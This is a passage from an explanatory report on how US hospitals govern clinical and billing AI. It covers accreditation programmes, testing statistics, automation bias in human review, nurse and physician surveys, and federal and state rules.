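The Joint Commission called its programme the first of its kind, but another accreditor, URAC, had launched an AI accreditation in 2025 for companies that develop healthcare AI and organisations that use it. The first three recipients, announced in August 2026, were Guidehealth, which runs population health platforms, the AI consulting firm RediMinds, and a specialty pharmacy called SandsRx. None is a hospital. Pennic (2026) reports in *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* that the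 evaluation led RediMinds to formalise its policy on unapproved AI tools and restrict what employees can enter into public chatbots. This is modest evidence that an outside review can change an organisation's practices. Hackensack Meridian hasn't reported a comparable change.

The American College of Radiology announced a narrower programme on 2 December 2026. It will evaluate how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with 10 pilot sites in 2027, according to Jeffries (2026), in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*. Reviewers can probably ask more precise questions in a programme for one specialty, because facilities use similar tools to read similar scans. The programme won't help with AI scribes in primary care or with billing. Both organisations call their approval "accreditation", although it concerns AI practices rather than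 a whole hospital.

### Objections to the certification

#### Hospitals can ignore it

The first organisations to earn the certification will tend to be those that already have good AI governance and so need it least. They have the most to gain from applying, since they can get public recognition for work they have already done. Hospitals with no governance have to do that work before they pay for the review.

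Hackensack Meridian fits this pattern. Joint Commission's *Hackensack Meridian Health Hospitals First in Nation to Achieve Sustainable Healthcare Certification* (2024) shows that it was also quick to adopt previous voluntary certifications. In late 2023, four of its hospitals were among the first in the country to earn a healthcare equity certification. Its success is very weak evidence of what an average hospital could do.

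Supporters can argue that the guidance is useful even to hospitals that never apply. The Joint Commission asked healthcare organisations how much work the certification would take, and Grubbs told Healthcare Dive that the commission made changes based on their answers. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, says many of the coalition's health systems are preparing to follow Hackensack Meridian in seeking certification.

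Legal pressure might persuade more reluctant hospitals to seek certification. Baker Donelson argues that certified organisations would have documented evidence of responsible practice, which might help them in a lawsuit, and that organisations without a comparable framework may face more scrutiny. This seems plausible, although the law firm advises hospitals on AI governance and so has an interest in saying it. An accreditation requirement would be a much stronger incentive. The National Law Review predicts that the guidance will influence accreditation, but the Joint Commission hasn't announced any such requirement.

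#### It checks process more than results

Even in a hospital with a policy, a complete inventory and well-trained staff, an AI scribe could still record fabricated findings that tired doctors miss. Certifying a hospital's processes helps patients only if those processes catch errors.

Nobody has a single measure of results that would suit every AI tool, and this is the best defence of the Joint Commission's approach. A sepsis model, a scribe and a coding tool fail in different ways, and a standard that specified an acceptable error rate for each would soon be out of date. Walders said the Joint Commission wrote the certification to last as AI evolves. The review also covers some evidence about performance, since the surveyor asked Hackensack Meridian for the data it had used to evaluate the tool.

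But the Joint Commission could ask for results without setting a universal pass mark. For example, it could require each hospital to report what share of a random sample of signed AI notes contained a serious error and what share of accepted AI billing suggestions failed an audit. Hospitals could choose their own measurement methods at first. Even rough figures would help the next reviewer see whether a hospital was improving.

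It's too early to know whether certification makes care safer. A single certified health system isn't enough for a comparison, and counts of incident reports could mislead, because a hospital with better governance may notice and report more incidents. Researchers would need to use the same method to look for errors at certified and uncertified hospitals, preferably before and after certification.

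#### Hospitals decide what it covers

Walders said it's up to the hospital whether to send AI in washing machines through governance, because a washing machine doesn't provide a clinical decision. That's reasonable for washing machines, but the same test would make governance optional for billing tools. A hospital could argue that it's optional for AI scribes too, since they only record what people said. A hospital that applied the test strictly could leave most of its generative AI out of governance.

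The written policy partly solves this problem, because if a hospital has to define which tools it governs, a reviewer can see what it has excluded and ask why. Hospitals would also find it hard to justify excluding scribes or coding tools, since the guidance defines health AI broadly. Still, two certified hospitals might govern very different sets of tools, and a patient couldn't tell this from the certificate. The Joint Commission could fix this fairly easily by having each certified organisation publish a list of the kinds of AI its policy covers.

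A flexible scope has advantages for small hospitals. If the Joint Commission required a full review of every product containing AI, a rural hospital with a tiny IT department might spend its time reviewing scheduling software and have less time for tools that can hurt someone.

#### Vendors belong to the coalition that helped write it

Some of CHAI's members sell AI to hospitals. They would benefit from standards that place no requirements on their products and make hospitals responsible for finding problems, as the certification broadly does. The guidance also argues that voluntary incident reporting is better than regulation that could limit innovation, a view many vendors would share.

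This doesn't show that vendors wrote the rules to suit themselves. The Joint Commission accredits hospitals and has no similar authority over software companies, so it would naturally focus on what hospitals do. Vendors also know things about their products that hospitals need to learn, so practical guidance would be hard to write without them. MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* (2026) reports that the Joint Commission consulted more than 20 coalitions and groups before issuing the 2025 guidance, so CHAI wasn't its only source of advice.

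Some of the guidance is clearly unwelcome to vendors, who would probably have removed it if they had controlled the process. It encourages hospitals to limit how vendors use and make money from data, to demand evidence of testing and bias checks, and to reserve the right to audit and penalise vendors. But hospitals only have to "consider" many of the contract terms, and a small hospital has little power to make a large vendor accept them. KHI acknowledges that when AI is built into an existing platform, the hospital may be able to do little more than read the vendor's disclosures and decide whether to look for another supplier.

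## How hospitals oversee AI in practice

Most US hospitals with predictive AI test at least some of it for accuracy and bias, but comparable national figures for generative AI don't seem to exist. With generative tools, hospitals rely heavily on a person to review and approve the output, but in experiments, people miss many of the mistakes. A missed mistake can stay in a patient's chart for years, even if the hospital bought the tool for billing.

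### One tool, from request to withdrawal

Duke Health in North Carolina has published one of the more complete accounts of how a health system oversees its algorithms. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (Bedoya et al., 2022) describes a programme that was managing 52 models. Each model goes through four phases and needs approval to move from one to the next. The phases are development, a silent evaluation on live data with the output hidden from clinicians, a limited release to find out whether the model helps, and general deployment.

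Duke built this process for predictive models, but with a few changes it would suit a generative tool. Suppose a hospital with a similar process is considering an LLM that reads inpatients' charts and suggests diagnoses that doctors may have forgotten to record.

The director of coding sends the AI committee a request that names the vendor, the problem, the staff who will see the suggestions, and one person responsible for the tool. The committee should also ask what result would make the hospital stop using the tool, because that is harder to agree on once the hospital has paid. Some tools arrive without such a request. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, a guide for academic medical centres, notes that Epic has embedded AI in clinical work at thousands of hospitals, most of which never had to make a deliberate purchasing decision. Someone therefore has to read the EHR vendor's update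 notes and refer new AI features to the committee.

Next, the committee gives the tool a risk rating, which determines how much testing it gets. A low rating would be a mistake because of where the tool's suggestions end up, though the director of coding would probably propose one on the grounds that the tool is administrative.

The hospital then tests the tool on its own patients, because a vendor's results may not hold up elsewhere. In the best-known example, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all inpatients. (Epic has since revised the model.)

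A silent test of the diagnosis tool could cover several hundred recent inpatients. Doctors would judge whether each suggestion fits the evidence in the chart, and would also read some charts for which the tool suggested nothing, to see what it missed. The hospital should break the results down by patient group. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI give the example of a tool developed on younger, healthier patients, which may do worse with older ones. They also recommend that hospitals ask vendors before purchase whether the vendor will test the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients.

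If the results are good, the committee might approve the tool for a trial on two wards. Training comes before the trial, and the tool's wrong suggestions from the silent test make good training material because they show coders and doctors what its mistakes look like on their own patients. The committee should judge the trial on more than revenue, since a tool that suggests many false diagnoses could make a lot of money over a short period.

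Once the tool is live, its owner could have a doctor check a random sample of 30 accepted suggestions each month. If 10% were unsupported, the sample would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. This would give only a rough estimate of the error rate, but it would quickly reveal a problem as large as the one the Blue Cross audit found, in which more than 80% of the audited anaemia diagnoses failed to meet clinical criteria.

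The guidance recommends that hospitals handle AI problems, such as a discharge summary that lists heart failure for a patient whose heart scan was normal, through the incident system they already use for other patient safety events. But the investigation has to be broader than it would be for one doctor's wrong diagnosis, because the software may have made the same mistake in hundreds of charts. The tool's owner should search for every patient for whom it made the same suggestion.

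Withdrawing an AI tool stops new errors but leaves the old ones in the charts. The hospital still has to find the accepted suggestions, review them, correct the charts and repay insurers where necessary. It can do this only if it has a log of what the tool suggested and who accepted each suggestion, so the hospital should require that log in the original contract.

### How many hospitals test their tools

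National data on testing cover predictive AI. The federal health IT office reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024 (ASTP, 2025). Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that 82% assessed their models for accuracy, 74% assessed them for bias, and 79% monitored them after launch.

ASTP found that fewer hospitals did this for all or most of their models. A hospital that tested three of its ten models could still count towards the 82%.

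Data from a year earlier look much worse. EMARKETER's *Most US hospitals aren’t testing their predictive AI models for bias* summarises a Health Affairs study by Paige Nong and colleagues, based on 2023 responses from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and of those, 61% evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | 2023, Nong and colleagues | 2024, ASTP |
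|---|---|---|
| Assessed models for accuracy | 61% | 82% |
| Assessed models for bias | 44% | 74% |
| Monitored models after launch | no figure | 79% |

Hospitals may be doing more bias testing, but a 30-point rise in one year is hard to believe. The two analyses may have set different thresholds for how many models a hospital had to test to count as testing for bias.

Hospitals in Nong's study were less likely to evaluate billing models than clinical ones, and were also less likely to evaluate models for outpatient follow-up, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. The article suggests that hospitals may wrongly see administrative tools as less risky. Nong warned that billing and scheduling models can worsen disparities or create barriers to care.

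Billing is also the fastest-growing use of predictive AI. In 2023, 36% of hospitals with predictive models used them to simplify or automate billing. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the share rose 25 percentage points over the following year, which would bring it to about 61%. The newest billing models may be better tested than the ones in Nong's data, but these figures don't measure testing.

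#### Who is accountable

In the federal survey, three-quarters of hospitals said several groups were accountable for evaluating predictive AI. The American Hospital Association seems to approve of this. Its *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) recommends setting up multidisciplinary oversight early and describes governance of these models as an emerging priority for hospital boards.

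Sharing the work makes sense because different departments notice different faults. A coder can spot a suggestion that breaks a billing rule, and a kidney specialist can spot one that makes no medical sense. But shared accountability can mean nobody has to act. With the diagnosis tool, IT might check that it runs, finance might check that it makes money, and the quality department might not know it exists. One named owner with the authority to switch the tool off would help.

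The federal survey also misses models that hospitals don't know they have. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* describes hospitals that have a governance committee but don't know which models are running.

### How a billing suggestion can affect care

The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance lets hospitals check administrative tools less often because these tools are further from decisions about patient care. But a tool that suggests diagnoses for billing can still indirectly affect those decisions.

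Consider a hypothetical 74-year-old woman in hospital with pneumonia:

1. The LLM finds a slightly raised blood marker of heart strain and one dose of a drug that removes excess fluid. It suggests acute heart failure, which would raise the payment.
2. A documentation specialist asks the doctor about it.
3. The doctor gets the question two days after the patient has gone home, along with several others, and clicks "agree". The diagnosis goes into the discharge summary.
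4. A nurse later copies it to the patient's problem list, the running list of conditions at the front of the chart.
5. Eight months later, the woman arrives in the emergency department with sepsis and dangerously low blood pressure. The doctor there sees a history of heart failure, worries about overloading her heart, and gives her less fluid than she needs.

Doctors must document every diagnosis to keep bills accurate, but here that rule also moves the software's mistake from the billing office into the medical record. Another AI tool could then repeat the mistake each time it summarises the chart, and may not mention how weak the original evidence was.

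If the woman really did have heart failure, the same steps would help her, because the emergency doctor would have a warning that the first doctor forgot to write down. So the danger comes from the false suggestions rather than the hospital's financial motive.

Nobody seems to have measured how often an AI billing suggestion misleads a later clinician. The Blue Cross audit didn't track what happened to the patients. The risk is plausible enough for a hospital to check for it without waiting for better data.

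Letters requesting prior authorisation carry a similar risk. If an LLM wrongly writes that a patient has already tried a cheaper drug without success, and the hospital saves the letter in the chart, a later doctor may avoid a drug that would have worked.

#### What risk rating such tools should get

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports a risk-rating method that the FDA has suggested for generative medical devices. The method considers how independently a tool acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Most billing tools aren't medical devices, but hospitals could rate them by the same two criteria. The ratings below are one reasonable way to do so.

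| Billing tool | Likely harm to a patient if it is wrong | Reasonable risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts which claims an insurer will deny | Very little | Low |
| Turns diagnoses that doctors have recorded into billing codes | Little, though the bill may be wrong | Low, with ordinary billing audits |
| Drafts prior authorisation letters | Delayed care, or a false treatment history in the chart | Medium |
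| Suggests diagnoses that no doctor has recorded | A false diagnosis in the chart | Medium, or high if the diagnosis would change treatment |
| Adds diagnoses to the chart without a doctor's approval | A false diagnosis that nobody has checked | High |

The rating should depend on what a tool can put into the chart, regardless of which department pays for it. Some coding software both assigns codes and suggests new diagnoses, so a single product may need two ratings. The hospital could use the lighter checks for assigning codes and treat the diagnosis suggestions like a clinical tool.

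Hospitals can also change how the tool words its question. AHIMA and ACDIS, professional bodies for health information and documentation staff, publish *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2022). It tells staff not to steer a doctor towards a particular diagnosis or mention the effect on payment, and it also covers questions generated by software. A neutral question would describe the blood test and the drug, then ask what they were for. Answering it would take the doctor more thought and time than clicking "agree".

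The medium rating for suggested diagnoses assumes that a doctor's approval is a real check. If doctors approve nearly everything, the tool is in effect acting on its own and should be rated high.

### When human review works

Reviewing an AI draft works best when the reviewer already knows the right answer and has time to check the draft against it. A doctor who reads an AI scribe's note right after a visit can remember whether the patient mentioned chest pain. Review works less well when the reviewer wasn't there, as with a coder reading a stranger's chart or a doctor answering a colleague's messages. Omissions are also harder to notice than errors, because the draft reads smoothly without the missing fact.

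In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to simulated patient messages, with errors planted in four of the drafts. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors on average and sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. The study was small, and doctors might be more careful with real patients they know, or less careful at the end of a long day.

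Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated only 20% correctly, and the most experienced about 45%.

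*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) found that explaining an AI model's predictions did little to protect clinicians from its errors. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients described in written cases. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw an image of which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by about 9 points.

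Coding tools usually explain a suggestion by showing the passage that supports it. This is probably more useful than a highlighted X-ray, since a coder can read the passage and check whether it mentions the condition. But it shows only the evidence in favour. A tool may quote one low blood count and omit the normal repeat test an hour later.

All three experiments took place outside live care, and two of them involved predictive AI, so they don't show what share of errors clinicians miss in signed notes. But they do give reason not to treat a signature as proof that someone has checked every sentence.

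#### Time pressure

Careful review also takes up some of the time that hospitals buy these tools to save. In the largest controlled study of AI scribes, clinicians saved about 16 minutes of documentation time per eight hours of scheduled patient care. That figure already accounts for any time they spent reviewing drafts. A doctor with 16 visits in those eight hours who spent one more minute checking each note would lose the whole saving.

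A hospital that promises its doctors extra time, or adds appointments because they have an AI scribe, gives them a reason to skim the scribe's notes. As a compromise, doctors could focus on the parts of a note where an error could do the most harm, such as drugs, doses, allergies and new diagnoses. They could check those against memory in much less than a minute, though some errors elsewhere would get through.

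#### Measuring the reviewers

A high rejection rate, like Cleveland Clinic's, suggests that reviewers are paying attention, but a low one is ambiguous. If coders accept 95% of suggestions, the tool may be excellent or the coders may have stopped reading them.

A hospital could test how well its staff catch AI errors by planting known errors in a training copy of the software and counting how many they find. If they catch nine out of ten, the hospital has some reason to rely on their review. If they catch only three, it needs a more accurate tool or a different check, because another reminder to read carefully probably won't be enough. Staff would know they were in a training session, so they would likely catch fewer errors in their daily work.

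#### Skill loss

Human review depends on the reviewer's skill, and regular use of AI may reduce that skill. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find polyps. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%.

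The study was observational, so a change in the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop. It also concerns a visual skill, and a doctor who stops typing notes may not lose anything similar. But writing an assessment forces a doctor to decide what is wrong with the patient, and a trainee who only edits drafts will get less practice at that, though nobody yet knows how much this matters.

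In the AMA's survey, 35% of physicians with less than ten years in practice were very or somewhat concerned about losing their skills, compared with 21% of those with more than 30 years. The survey measured worry rather than skill loss, but the least experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were also the most likely to follow bad advice. It would therefore make sense for hospitals to have trainees write some of their notes and assessments without AI.

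### What doctors and nurses say

In the AMA survey, 85% of physicians wanted a say in AI adoption, but many had little preparation for it. Although 73% had received some AI training, only 11% of those, or about 8% of all who answered, had received "a lot" from any source. The most common source was their employer, and 92% wanted more training.

Only 14% of physicians chose AI companies as a preferred source of training, while 49% wanted AI to be part of their EHR training and 39% wanted a practice environment where they could experiment. A practice environment would also be a good place to plant errors and test whether physicians catch them.

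Physicians ranked seven possible regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI. Clear liability rules were the most common first choice, at 31%, and had the best average rank, at 3.0, followed by monitoring of tools after they reach the market, at 3.4. Their concern about liability is understandable, since a doctor who signs an AI-written note takes responsibility for text generated by a company's software, which the hospital chose.

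Fewer physicians also worry about patient privacy with tools from their own institution (42%) than with outside tools (71%). This suggests that doctors assume someone at the hospital has checked the tools, though it doesn't show that hospital tools are safer. That assumption makes it worse if a hospital hasn't checked them.

#### Nurses

Nurses report even less guidance. Incredible Health's *Annual State of Nursing Report* (2026) surveyed 2,240 US nurses and found that 44% used AI at work, up from 15% a year earlier. Only 8% said their employer had communicated a clear AI strategy for their role, and only 17% said so where AI was already available. One in five said AI tools "just appear", and 46% had received no AI training in the past year.

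A survey by Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells clinical software, had similar results. Only 22% of nurses said their institution had published policies on generative AI, and 22% said it required formal training before nurses used the tools. More than half worried that generative AI could weaken decision-making skills or lead to overreliance.

These answers reflect what nurses know about, so they don't show that 78% of hospitals lack a policy. But a policy that nurses haven't heard of provides little more oversight than having no policy.

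#### Does training save nurses time?

Incredible Health reports that 24% of trained AI users save more than an hour a day, compared with 16% of untrained users. It calls training the top factor in whether AI saves time, but the survey can't separate the effect of training from other differences between the two groups.

Trained and untrained nurses may themselves differ, apart from the quality of their hospitals' tools and staffing. Nurses who enjoy using AI may both seek out a course and find more ways to save time. Frequent use may also explain the difference in time saved, since 68% of regular users saved more than 15 minutes a day, compared with 46% of occasional users. If trained nurses use AI more often, some of their advantage may come from practice, or from having jobs with more paperwork that AI can do. The time savings are all nurses' own estimates, and those who spent hours in training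 may be inclined to think it helped.

Incredible Health doesn't make clear which nurses count as trained. It describes them as having "proper training" in one place and "some AI training" in another, and gives no sample sizes. Only 5% of nurses said they had formal training that prepared them well. If the 24% refers to those nurses, it is based on roughly 50 to 110 people, and a gap of eight points could be due to chance. If it refers to everyone with any training, the sample is probably around 500, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

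A hospital could test this fairly cheaply by giving every ward the same tool, choosing at random which wards get training first, and using EHR records to compare how long nurses spend charting. It should also compare errors, since training might slow nurses down by teaching them to check more.

Incredible Health runs a hiring marketplace for nurses and sells services to their employers, so it has an interest in persuading hospitals to do more for staff. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* reports a different main obstacle, the accuracy of AI output, which was nurses' most common concern in 2026. The share who named lack of knowledge among their top three concerns fell from 36% in 2024 to 22% in 2026. Training can help nurses recognise an inaccurate tool but can't make it accurate.

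Consulting nurses early may help too. In the Incredible Health survey, 74% of nurses whose employers had consulted them about the choice of tools trusted AI, compared with 38% of those whose employers never had. Employers that consult their nurses probably do other things well, so consultation may not explain the whole gap. More trust also isn't always better, because people readily accept wrong suggestions.

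### Checks from outside the hospital

#### Reporting errors to ECRI

The patient safety organisation ECRI takes confidential reports of AI errors from hospitals and clinicians. If ten hospitals each report one case of an AI scribe doubling a drug dose, ECRI has good reason to suspect the software.

*ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) also describes an ECRI survey of 124 hospital leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading. About 9%, or 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. Another 35% were unsure, but the article is inconsistent about whether they were unsure that an error had occurred or that one had reached a patient.

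These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody counted how many outputs the hospitals' tools produced. They probably also undercount errors, because safety leaders mostly learn of errors when someone reports them, and a false diagnosis that looks like any other may never prompt a report. ECRI's network has the same weakness, so it can supplement but not replace a hospital's own sampling of notes.

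#### The FDA

The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices on 18 August, asking for advice on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper imposes no rules. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

On 19 October, the American Hospital Association sent the FDA its recommendations on regulating medical devices that use generative AI (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). Provider groups asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026).

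There is a good case for this. A developer knows how it built the model and can collect results from hundreds of hospitals, while a small rural hospital may have nobody who can test it. But a developer can't see everything that happens after installation. It may not know that a hospital's doctors are too busy to read drafts, or that its older scanners produce poorer images, so the hospital would still have to check how well the tool works there. Providers also have an interest in shifting liability to someone else.

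The association had taken a similar position in a December 2025 letter to the FDA. According to AHA, it wanted standards for evaluating devices after deployment to apply to vendors and developers. 24x7 reports that it also asked the FDA to exclude administrative AI and certain decision support tools that the law doesn't treat as medical devices. The association argued that extra monitoring of lower-risk tools could divert attention from those most closely tied to diagnosis and treatment.

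That limit would exclude many of the generative tools that hospitals use, including most scribes and coding software. Even a strict FDA rule making developers responsible for their devices wouldn't cover the software that suggested heart failure for the woman with pneumonia. The FDA may still learn more about such tools, because the law requires it to report on the health risks and benefits of software that isn't a medical device. The AHA sent comments for that report too.

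#### Other federal measures

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the federal agency that funds research on the quality and safety of care, launched its Super Intelligence for Healthcare Improvement Initiative on 7 October 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. AHRQ (2026) announced the initiative as a prize competition to transform healthcare evidence and data, so it looks more like a way to encourage new AI than to check the AI that hospitals already have, although better evidence could eventually help with both.

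Two older federal rules affect hospitals more directly. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* describes one, a 2024 regulation that requires certified EHRs to include information about the AI and predictive models built into them. Hospitals can use it to judge whether a model suits their patients. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements, so hospitals would be wise to ask for the same information in their contracts.

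The other rule, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, bans discrimination in healthcare programmes that receive federal money. Since May 2025 it has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the tools they use for clinical decisions could discriminate, and to reduce that risk. This gives hospitals a legal reason to test those tools for bias, but the rule generally doesn't cover automated coding, which is also outside the guidance's main advice on monitoring.

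#### State laws

Several states have passed laws that directly regulate hospitals' use of generative AI. Under California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must tell them that AI generated the message and how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed are exempt.

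This exception gives hospitals a sensible reason to have clinicians check drafts, but the law can't ensure that they check them well. In the portal message experiment, doctors reviewed the drafts and still missed most of the planted errors. A patient in California who got one of those replies might not know that AI wrote it.

In Texas, SB 1188 has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records the AI creates and tell patients that they use it since September 2025. Another Texas law, HB 149, has required healthcare providers to disclose the use of AI in a patient's care since January 2026, with some allowance for emergencies. Neither law sets an acceptable error rate.

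Illinois has gone further in mental health care, barring AI since August 2025 from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy. Licensed professionals can still use it for administrative work, but they need a patient's written consent before using it to record or transcribe a therapy session. A health system with clinics in several states may therefore need different procedures for the same AI scribe, depending on the patient's location and the type of visit.

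States have also regulated AI use by the insurers that hospitals bill. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary, so health plans can't rely on AI alone. But a reviewer who handles hundreds of AI-recommended denials a day could start approving them without checking, as a hospital doctor might with AI-suggested diagnoses.
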